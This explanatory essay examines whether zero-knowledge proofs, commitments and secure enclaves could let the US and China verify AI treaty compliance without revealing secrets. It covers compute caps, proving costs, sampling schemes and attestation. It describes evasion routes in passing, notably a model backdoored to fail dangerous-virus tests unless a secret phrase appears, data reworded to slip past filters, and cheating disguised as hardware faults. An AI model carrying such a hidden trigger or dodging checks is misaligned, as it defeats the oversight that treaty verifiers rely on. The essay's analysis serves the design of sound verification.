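# Can cryptography and secure hardware answer great powers' secrecy objections to AI verification?

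## The secrecy objection and the proposed technical answer

Verification is the part of an international agreement that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have used satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspectors. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need checks too, since a state that held back while a rival carried on in secret could fall badly behind. But AI companies and their governments closely guard the computers, software and buildings that inspectors would need to examine. The secrecy objection is that an inspector who learns enough about them to confirm compliance may also learn enough to copy or attack them. The proposed answer is to use cryptography and chip design to let a state prove that it has kept the rules while revealing almost nothing else.

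Secrecy objections to verification are older than AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three. Each inspection offered assurance but also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things as well, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks.

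The matter became practical for AI in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that no single company can credibly slow down on its own.

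### What a state might have to prove

Writers on the subject borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state or company that must show it complies, and the verifier is the state or body that checks the claim. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both.

Verification would mostly cover the training of AI models. A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that produces those numbers from data. The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, the number of FLOP in a run is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps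 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice, so one chip would need about eighty years for the run and a thousand chips about a month.

A cap on training compute is the simplest rule to state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would be well below the compute used for the models of 2025. Daley considers a weaker agreement with no cap, in which each side would declare in advance any run above an agreed size, giving the other warning of what it is building.

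Other rules concern what a model can do or what went into it. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule requiring developers to test the most advanced models for whether they help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to hold off large-scale deployment until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. It also lists limits on training with weapons data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* adds a claim to verify about hardware, that a given set of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training any. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the answer.

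### What an inspection would give away

The obvious way to check any of this is to send inspectors. Scher and colleagues would do so at first, giving them continuing physical access to the chips, and list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Four kinds of secret are at risk, and the technical tools protect some better than others.

Model weights are the most portable secret. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run.

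Training methods (the code, the choice and order of data, the settings) are harder to steal in full, but a rival can benefit from just a part of them. An inspector who reads a training run's records to add up its FLOP will also see how the developer designed the model, and will remember it. Baker and colleagues count both weights and algorithms as an AI company's core intellectual property.

Capability level, meaning what a state's best model can do, is a different kind of secret because a rival can use it for planning but cannot copy it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may be bluffing about its power, which an inspection could expose.

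The sources disagree about how sensitive the location and size of facilities are. Baker and colleagues think this information is less sensitive. They note that a rival could use it to pick military targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, finds that openness and security conflict most where location or computing capacity could reveal something strategic. The sensitivity probably depends largely on whose chips they are. A large commercial data centre and its power supply are hard to hide from satellites. A military that regards its chips as part of its strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are. For that case, Harack and colleagues suggest monitored data centres in movable containers.

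Cryptography works on data, so it is most useful for keeping model weights and methods secret. It can do less to hide a model's capability level if the rule being verified covers capability, because the verifier is then entitled to information about it. It does little to conceal a building that inspectors must enter to check the equipment.

Commercial secrecy has helped prevent verification before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and according to Harack and colleagues, one of the main reasons is that effective checks would have meant collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. AI, like biotechnology, has both civilian and military uses.

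### Fingerprints, commitments and signatures

The technical proposals use a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the result from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

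A commitment is a published value that fixes data without revealing it. Suppose a company wants to commit to the claim that a run took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If it published a hash of that number alone, a rival could hash every plausible number until one matched. So the company hashes the number together with a long random string and publishes the result, which reveals nothing to the rival. The company can no longer change the number, since a different one would give a different hash, but the number it committed to may still be false.

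Training data can run to a billion documents, and a verifier would need all of them to check a single hash of the whole collection. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one document without seeing the others. The prover hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. This hash, called the root, serves as the commitment. With eight documents, a prover can show that document 3 belongs to the set by providing that document and three hashes: the one for document 4, the joint one for 1 and 2, and the joint one for 5 to 8. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the commitment. For a billion documents, the prover needs to provide only thirty hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

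A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. A chip can hold its own private key and sign a statement about which program it is running. Trust in that statement depends on the secrecy of the key and the honesty of whoever built the chip.

### The hopeful argument

Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that if the United States and China agreed to an AI oversight treaty, they could check each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets". Both sides would first read and approve a program. The program would then run on the prover's private data, and the verifier would see only the result, with good grounds to believe that the right program had run on the right data. Human inspectors notice and remember things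 outside their task, but both sides can check every byte of a program to make sure that it keeps nothing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes much the same goal, in which parties could attest to how a system was trained, tested and used "without compromising" its security or proprietary information.

Harack and colleagues sketch how this might work. The prover's data centre produces commitments to its data and code as it runs. Later the prover brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. A program there checks the data against the commitments and tests whether the computation followed the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building. The scheme also protects the verifier's secrets, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions beforehand could train a model to pass.

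Three tools recur in these proposals:

- A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier, by mathematics, that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies this to a model's answers: the developer commits to a model, then proves that each answer came from it.
- A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a chip meant to run a program so that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter it. It would run an agreed test on a secret model and sign the result.
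- An attested log is a record of what a machine did, signed or hashed so that later changes show. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the amount of computing and, through hashes, the training data among the things that such records could establish.

This has become a sizable research field. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

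The advocates acknowledge that the tools have limits. Harack thinks current enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it "might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break them. Harack and colleagues say a perfect system would remove the conflict between transparency and security, but that no real system will be perfect. The UN board found no consensus on whether hardware for verification between states is feasible. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

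A spread that wide suggests that the experts are not all judging the same claim. The hope is really a chain of claims, and it needs six things to be true:

1. The parties can write the rule as a statement that a computer can check.
2. The prover can show compliance for the largest current models without disclosing them. A method that works on a small model and would take centuries on a large one does not help.
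3. The evidence covers everything the state's computers did. A flawless proof about a declared training run has no bearing on a data centre that the state never declared. Anthropic, in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes, warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".
4. Both sides trust the equipment. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and either side may suspect a hidden back door.
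5. The answers, and the process of checking, leak nothing of value.
6. Fear of disclosure is what holds states back. If a leading state simply prefers to keep its lead, better privacy will not change its mind. Verification, in Daley's words, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

### Which rules a computer can check

The first condition holds for some rules but not others. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues), addresses the general problem of turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

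A compute threshold comes closest, but its wording matters. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. It also includes operations on whole numbers, so changing the number format doesn't avoid the threshold either.

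Verifying that a state obeyed a compute limit does not ensure that the limit still tracks the danger. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained at a given scale rises quickly as algorithms and data improve. A state could honestly prove that it stayed under 10^24 FLOP and still have trained a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues treat writing rules that achieve their purpose as an open problem, separate from checking compliance.

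A computer can check that a model scored below 20% on a test before deployment, but not that the model is safe to deploy. How far the score supports a claim of safety depends on how good the test is. The UN board judged current methods for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving much about them to anyone else.

Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a violation could then be very small. A ban on training a model mainly for weapons work is therefore much easier to check than a ban on including even one forbidden file.

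Some rules can hardly be turned into checks on computation. Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. A new idea for an algorithm can begin on a whiteboard, where there is no computation to hash or sign, so they rely on interviews and whistleblowers for this part of the treaty.

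## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

For rules that do concern computation, zero-knowledge proofs would require the least trust between the parties. The prover can produce one on ordinary computers, and the verifier can check it on their own. As Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than on trust in a chip maker. It is uncertain which claims about training the method can handle, and whether it would be too expensive for a large model.

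### What a proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement and a secret that makes the statement true, which cryptographers call the witness. The statement might be that the model behind a certain commitment scored 17% on a certain list of questions. The witness would then be the model's weights, together with every intermediate number in the calculation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties that such a proof needs:

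- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a prover with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness.

Cryptographers establish the last property without listing everything that a clever verifier might work out. They use a simulator, a program that does not have the secret. If the simulator can produce exchanges that nobody can tell apart from real ones, then a real exchange cannot have taught the verifier anything about the secret. The simulator can do this because it can choose the verifier's random questions in advance. A real prover must commit before learning the questions, so a dishonest prover cannot do the same.

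### A random check of a matrix product

Training is mostly multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices without redoing the multiplication, and his method is a good introduction to how the proofs work.

Suppose the prover multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover reports a result C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number is wrong and should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and does three small calculations:

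1. B times r gives (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38).
2. A times that result gives (28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236).
3. C times r gives (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239).

If C were the true product, the last two results would match for every choice of r. They differ, so the verifier rejects C. The verifier would have missed the error only if the second random number had been 0. That is very unlikely when the verifier draws from a very large range of numbers.

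Freivalds' check saves more work on larger matrices. Multiplying two matrices, each with 16,384 rows and columns, a size that occurs in large language models, takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications. The check takes about 800 million, which is about 5,500 times fewer.

The check needs exact arithmetic, so proof systems work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed, very large prime. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so results are rounded after each operation. Most proof systems for AI therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, and the proof is about the converted model rather than the original.

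### What must be added to hide the matrices

Freivalds' check keeps nothing secret, because the verifier sees A, B and C. If the prover hid B and sent only the product of B and r, each answer would still give the verifier one equation about every row of B. For a matrix with 16,384 columns, 16,384 such answers would let the verifier solve for the whole matrix. The prover could also invent answers, since nothing would tie them to a particular B.

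In the system of Liang and colleagues, the prover first commits to each row of each matrix. The commitment to a row (m₁, m₂) is m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + ρh, where g₁, g₂ and h are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a fresh random number that the prover keeps secret. Anyone can add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the whole numbers from the result with ordinary computers. Like the random string in a hash commitment, the random term ρh stops the verifier from confirming a guess.

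The verifier can add these commitments without opening them. For example, twice the commitment to one row plus three times the commitment to another is a commitment to twice the first row plus three times the second. The verifier can therefore choose random multipliers, as in Freivalds' check, and compute the commitment to the resulting mixture without seeing any of the rows.

The sumcheck protocol connects the matrices to each other. Every number in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products, and the protocol halves the number of terms in each round, so a sum of a million terms takes twenty rounds. Each time, the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a short formula, and the verifier checks that it agrees with the previous one. At the end, only a claim about a single value computed from each committed matrix remains. The prover proves this claim against the commitment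 without revealing the row mixture behind the value. Additional random masks keep the prover's answers during the rounds from revealing anything.

Some steps in a neural network, such as the exponentials that turn a model's raw scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these steps, the two sides agree on a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair used in the secret calculation appears in the table.

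A large quantum computer could reverse the scheme's elliptic-curve arithmetic, which would let a cheating prover open a commitment to false values. But it could not recover the weights from the commitments, because the random term makes every possible row equally consistent with what the verifier sees. This should reassure a state that worries a rival will store today's proofs and decode them in twenty years. To protect the verifier as well, a treaty could use proofs built from hashes, which Xia and colleagues describe as plausibly safe against quantum computers.

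### Proofs about a run and proofs about a model

Researchers have built two kinds of proof that are easy to confuse. One, a proof of training, shows that a committed model came from running a declared procedure on committed data. It has to cover the forward pass, in which the model makes predictions; backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error; and the weight update. Verifying a compute cap requires a proof like this, because nobody can work out from the finished weights how many FLOP the training used.

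A proof about a finished model shows that the committed weights give a certain result on certain inputs. It does not cover how the model was trained, so the prover only has to prove forward passes, however long the training lasted. This is the right kind of proof for a rule about test scores.

The main systems differ in which of these they prove and how large a model they can handle. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

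| System | What the proof covers | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | A full training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | A full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | A fine-tuning step that changes a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | A forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
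| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Main components of a forward pass over 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the teams used different machines, security levels and number formats. The times for zkDL and Kaizen, for example, differ about a thousandfold for networks of the same size.

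zkDL's speed comes partly from how it handles ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is not ordinary arithmetic, so it interrupts the chain of sums from one layer of the network to the next. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) had the prover commit separately to the sign and the size of each number, which turns ReLU back into arithmetic. Once those values are fixed, the prover can bundle similar operations from different layers and steps into one proof instead of going through the layers in order. In their tests, proving a step in sequence took 49 seconds. Bundling within the step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and bundling 16 steps together cut the average to 0.84 seconds per step. These tests used a simple network for recognising small images. Kaizen's figure, which Liang and colleagues quote, is for a different type of image network, and Srivastava, Arora and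 Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that it was a simplified version.

Srivastava and colleagues also give an idea of how much extra time and data secrecy requires. An earlier zero-knowledge system needed 72 seconds and 350 megabytes to train a simple statistical model on 262,144 items and prove that it had done so. Their own method took 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes for the same task, but it relies on a trusted auditor who repeats the training and sees the data.

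VeriLoRA handles models a thousand times larger than zkDL's by proving an easier task. It covers low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. The prover can therefore commit to the large model once, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights and would require a new commitment at every step. Even so, a step with a proof takes about a thousand times as long as one without. When Xia and colleagues ran a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens of text, a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

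These proofs take a lot of computation and memory because they must cover every step between input and output. An AI chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and soon discards the intermediate results, but the prover must commit to most of those results and works with numbers of up to about 256 bits. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on a single chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

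### Testing a secret model

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest of these systems to what a treaty on dangerous capabilities would need. The verifier first chooses the kind of test and the range of acceptable scores. The prover commits to the weights, and only then does the verifier reveal the test material. The prover computes the score and proves that the committed weights produced it. This order stops the prover from tailoring the model to the questions, and the verifier can check the proof in under half a second.

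Liang and colleagues obtained the published times by timing the main components of the calculation separately, on made-up data of the right dimensions, and adding up the results for each model. They did not time a complete proof for a real model on real text. For the 13-billion-weight model, they also estimated some component times from measurements at other sizes. The totals leave out the time needed to commit to the weights, which was 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, although the prover can reuse the commitment in later tests.

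The proof covers a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale. The parties to a treaty would need some assurance that this copy behaves like the model in use, especially if the score is close to the limit. The prover also sees the questions, too late to train for them, but it could still learn any weapons knowledge they contain.

Finally, the verifier must know the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Most of the earlier systems have the same weakness or a worse one. In zkDL, the two sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the method for updating the weights and the learning rate. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking procedure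 contains a description of it. Baker and colleagues also list exposed architectures among the reasons such proofs are not yet practical. Zero knowledge hides only what the designers put into the witness, which in these systems is the weights and the data. Much of a developer's method stays in the public statement.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

Baker and colleagues' other reason was the extra computing required. Their 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND estimates that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computing needed by about 500,000. This estimate has been influential, but it comes from a rough and probably mistaken calculation in a footnote.

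One estimate is that proving a language model's forward pass takes about 536,000 times as long as running it. The estimate starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model, and assumes that the pass covered one token. In an ordinary benchmark, the same model on the same chip produced 668 tokens a second, and 668 times 803 is about 536,000. But Xia and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. On that reading, proving takes about 260 times as long.

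That is likely too low, because a chip processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer, and the benchmark of 668 tokens a second appears to be for generation. Processing 2,048 tokens with a model of this size takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which the chip can do in a fraction of a second. The overhead would then be a factor of 2,000 to 5,000, not far from VeriLoRA's factor of 1,000.

Even these numbers are out of date for proofs about a model's answers. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system called Attestable that can prove 53 tokens a second, faster than people read, for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100 chip. It uses 8-bit whole numbers, a format that suits both the chip and the proof. The computation needed to prove what a finished model does has therefore fallen to a level that could be acceptable in a treaty, at least for models of this size.

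Proving a whole training run still takes far too much computation. A thousand H100s would need a month for a run at the draft treaty's cap, and with a thousandfold overhead they would need about eighty years to prove it. That overhead is for fine-tuning a small add-on, which is easier to prove than training every weight.

### Checking a sample of the run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed avoiding this cost by proving only a small random sample of the run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). They estimate that the developer's costs would rise by about 2 to 10% and that a working prototype could be ready in about three years.

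The scheme works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six tables of intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes them. Devices on the cables between machines make a separate record, so that the developer cannot commit to a computation that never took place.
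3. Once the record is final, the verifier reveals a random choice of steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The verifier had committed to this choice before training, so neither side can adjust it later.
4. The developer repeats the chosen steps and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers match the published roots and follow from the committed inputs.

In this system, the architecture is part of the secret witness, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier systems. According to the paper, a verifier could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

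The proposal also checks the actual floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, by recomputing each sampled number exactly as the chip did, including the rounding. It can't use Freivalds' check for this, because that check adds numbers in a different order from the original calculation, and the order can change the result of a floating-point sum. For example, if a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Freivalds' check would therefore reject honest results.

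Proving each number this way takes a lot of computation, so the scheme depends on sampling. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, the paper's estimates imply that 1,024 chips would take about 170 years to prove every multiplication in a single training step. With sampling, they would take about seven hours, at a cost of $14,000. Doing that for all 100,000 steps of a run would still cost $1.4 billion, compared with roughly $100 million to train the model. The verifier would therefore also have to sample the steps. The paper suggests ten full-step proofs and about ten thousand smaller checks, for a total of $326,000.

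### What a sample can miss

The chance of missing an error is easy to calculate. If a fraction f of the numbers in a table are wrong and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance that every checked number is correct is (1 − f)^k. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose k = 4,605:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks miss all of them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10^20 |
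| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

One table in a step of Llama 3.1 has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 34 million numbers. More than 3,000 of them could be wrong and the check would probably still miss them all. The verifier can take a larger sample, but the work rises in proportion. If 0.01% of the numbers were wrong, reducing the chance of missing them all to 1% would take about 46,000 checks per table.

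The same formula applies to the choice of steps. If the developer cheated in 1% of the steps, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 4 times in 100,000. If they cheated in one step out of 100,000, the sample would miss it 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call the scheme "detection-grade". It saves work over a full proof largely by checking much less, so it provides statistical evidence about the run as a whole and a cryptographic guarantee only for the sampled parts.

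How much this matters depends on the rule. Cheating on a compute cap is only worthwhile on a large scale. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared data would use undeclared data in half the steps, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. With 10% extra data, the same chance would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run, far less than checking the whole procedure. Sampling helps less with a ban on certain training data, because violations can be very small, and nobody has yet worked out how small a deviation could still be useful to a cheater.

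Hardware errors further complicate verification. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and the paper estimates that this would happen a hundred to a thousand times in a run of this size. A developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults. Verifiers would need a way to tell the two apart, or honest developers would face accusations over faulty chips.

### How solid the proposal is

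Nearly all of these figures are estimates. The main exception is the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable. The scheme requires repeatability because the developer must reproduce the committed numbers to the last digit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown using a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips. Training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. They have not yet measured the proving speed, and say the speed they assumed may be optimistic.

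The design covers only the initial training of dense models, in which every weight helps process every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. According to the paper, both are increasingly important at the frontier. The design also does not cover runs spread over several data centres. A developer of leading models therefore could not use the scheme as it stands, even if every estimate in it were right.

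The paper lists thirteen open problems and calls proving backpropagation the riskiest. zkDL proved backpropagation for a network with 10 million weights in 2023, and VeriLoRA has done it for the add-on weights of models with up to 13 billion. These results contradict a literal reading of one statement in the paper, that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million weights or more. The paper describes both systems in its review of earlier work.

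A later passage makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence, which is that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. zkDL used rounded whole numbers and a much simpler network. VeriLoRA also used rounded numbers and updated only the add-on. These systems show that backpropagation can be proved in zero knowledge, but not that a proof can reproduce a chip's rounding through a complete training step, as the proposal requires. The proposal's first planned test is on a language model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the scheme if that test failed for a fundamental reason.

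The title's claim that verification for frontier training "is possible" is therefore a reasonable conjecture but not yet a result. The paper does show that the 500,000-fold estimate is not fixed. The overhead depends heavily on what the verifier needs proved, and verifying a compute cap requires much less than a proof of every operation.

### From provable statements to policy aims

Zero-knowledge proofs can show compliance with many kinds of rules. Under the June 2026 proposal, a developer could commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP, and each proof would update a running total and show that the total was still below the limit. The developer could also promise that a run would include no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter would flag less than a certain share of the training data. zkLLMPoT also covers scores on a test that the verifier chooses.

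All of these are statements about a specific calculation. A treaty usually has a different kind of aim, such as preventing any state from having a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon. The claim that a model can't do this covers everything it might do, for any user, with any wording of the request and after any further training. Nobody knows how to write that claim as a calculation with a yes-or-no result, so a zero-knowledge proof can't establish it.

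A developer could prove a test score instead, but a valid proof of a low score can be misleading. The developer could train a model to answer questions about dangerous viruses badly unless the request contains a secret phrase. Making the developer commit to the weights before seeing the questions would not prevent this, because the developer only needs to know the subject of the test. The proof would be correct, but anyone who knew the phrase could still get accurate answers about dangerous viruses. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

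A limit on training data has a similar weakness. If the filter is public, a developer can reword forbidden material until the filter no longer flags it, then produce a valid proof that the dataset passed.

Better cryptography cannot close this gap, since the proof already establishes what it was designed to establish. Baker and colleagues suggest using cautious thresholds where a precise rule is impossible, and revising them as understanding improves. They also doubt that any fixed limit on computing or capability could hold indefinitely. In their view, verification could keep the most advanced models under oversight long enough for others to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

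## Enclaves and attestation

Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, can establish many of the same facts about a secret model as cryptographic proofs, with far less computation. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, so nobody has to prove the individual multiplications, and the program runs at close to normal speed. But this works only if the chip is secure. If a state can read the data inside it or get it to sign a false statement, the verifier has no mathematical proof to rely on instead.

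### Keeping the operator out

Data centres often run several virtual machines on one server, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read everything in their memory, so whoever controls it can read the customers' data. The enclaves that matter most for AI are confidential virtual machines, which the hypervisor can start and stop but whose memory it cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

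The chip isolates the enclave by denying other software access to its memory. In a paper on running models confidentially, Anthropic notes that even the kernel, the core of the operating system, cannot access the enclave, and that the usual tools for pausing or tracing a program do not work inside it.

Isolation does not help if someone examines the memory chips, which are separate from the processor. The processor therefore encrypts whatever the enclave keeps in them. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

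Encryption does not hide which parts of memory a program uses, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). In 2026, researchers reported that a malicious operator could infer sensitive data from this pattern of memory use. According to Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidelines when they write the enclave's software.

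Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. In this mode, the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU also signs its own attestation, which the verifier checks together with the processor's.

### Showing which program is running

An operator could still promise to run one program and secretly run another. Attestation is the defence against this, and it begins as the enclave starts up. The hardware "measures" the software, which means that it hashes each layer before running it. A special register on the chip combines the hashes. If M₀ is the register's starting value, the first two updates are:

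- M₁ = hash(M₀, hash of the firmware)
- M₂ = hash(M₁, hash of the operating system)

This continues up to the test program. A change to any layer changes every later value, so the final value identifies all the software and the order in which it loaded.

The chip then uses a private key to sign a report containing this final value. It derives the key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip during production. The report also includes a random number that the verifier has just sent. Without this number, the operator could run the agreed program once, keep the report, and present it later while running something else.

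The verifier also needs to know that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one, so the manufacturer issues certificates. Typically, the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for the chip's key, the chip's key signs one for a separate attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. The verifier needs only the manufacturer's public root key in advance and can then check each signature in turn. Anyone who obtained one of the private keys could forge a report without running the program.

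The measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which program it stands for. With a reproducible build, anyone can turn the published source code into a bit-for-bit identical file and calculate the measurement that the chip should report. This does not work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because manufacturers keep that code closed. Trask and colleagues note that users can insist on a recent version of it but otherwise have to trust the manufacturer.

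If everything matches, the verifier can send its own data to the enclave. The enclave creates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. The verifier uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, which should ensure that only the enclave can read the data.

### A secret test for a secret model

Trask and colleagues introduce the idea with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. They could write a short program that takes two numbers, outputs the name of the person with the larger one, and deletes everything else. Each reads the program and checks the enclave's attestation before sending in a number.

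A treaty could use the same method. Suppose it allows a developer to release a model only if the model correctly answers fewer than 20% of the questions in a weapons test. The verifier has 1,000 secret questions, and the prover has the secret weights.

1. The two sides write a program that loads a model, asks it the questions, counts the correct answers, and outputs "pass" if there are fewer than 200. Both read the source code, build the program themselves, and get the same measurement.
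2. One side starts an enclave with this program. Each side sends it a random number, receives a signed report, and checks the certificates and the measurement.
3. The prover sends the encrypted weights. The program hashes them and checks the result against a commitment that the prover published earlier.
4. The verifier sends the encrypted questions and answers.
5. The program runs the test and counts, say, 173 correct answers. It outputs "pass", signed together with the hashes of the weights and of the test, then erases its data and shuts down.

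The verifier learns that the model passed, but not its score or any of its answers. The prover never sees the questions, unlike in the zero-knowledge system zkLLMPoT.

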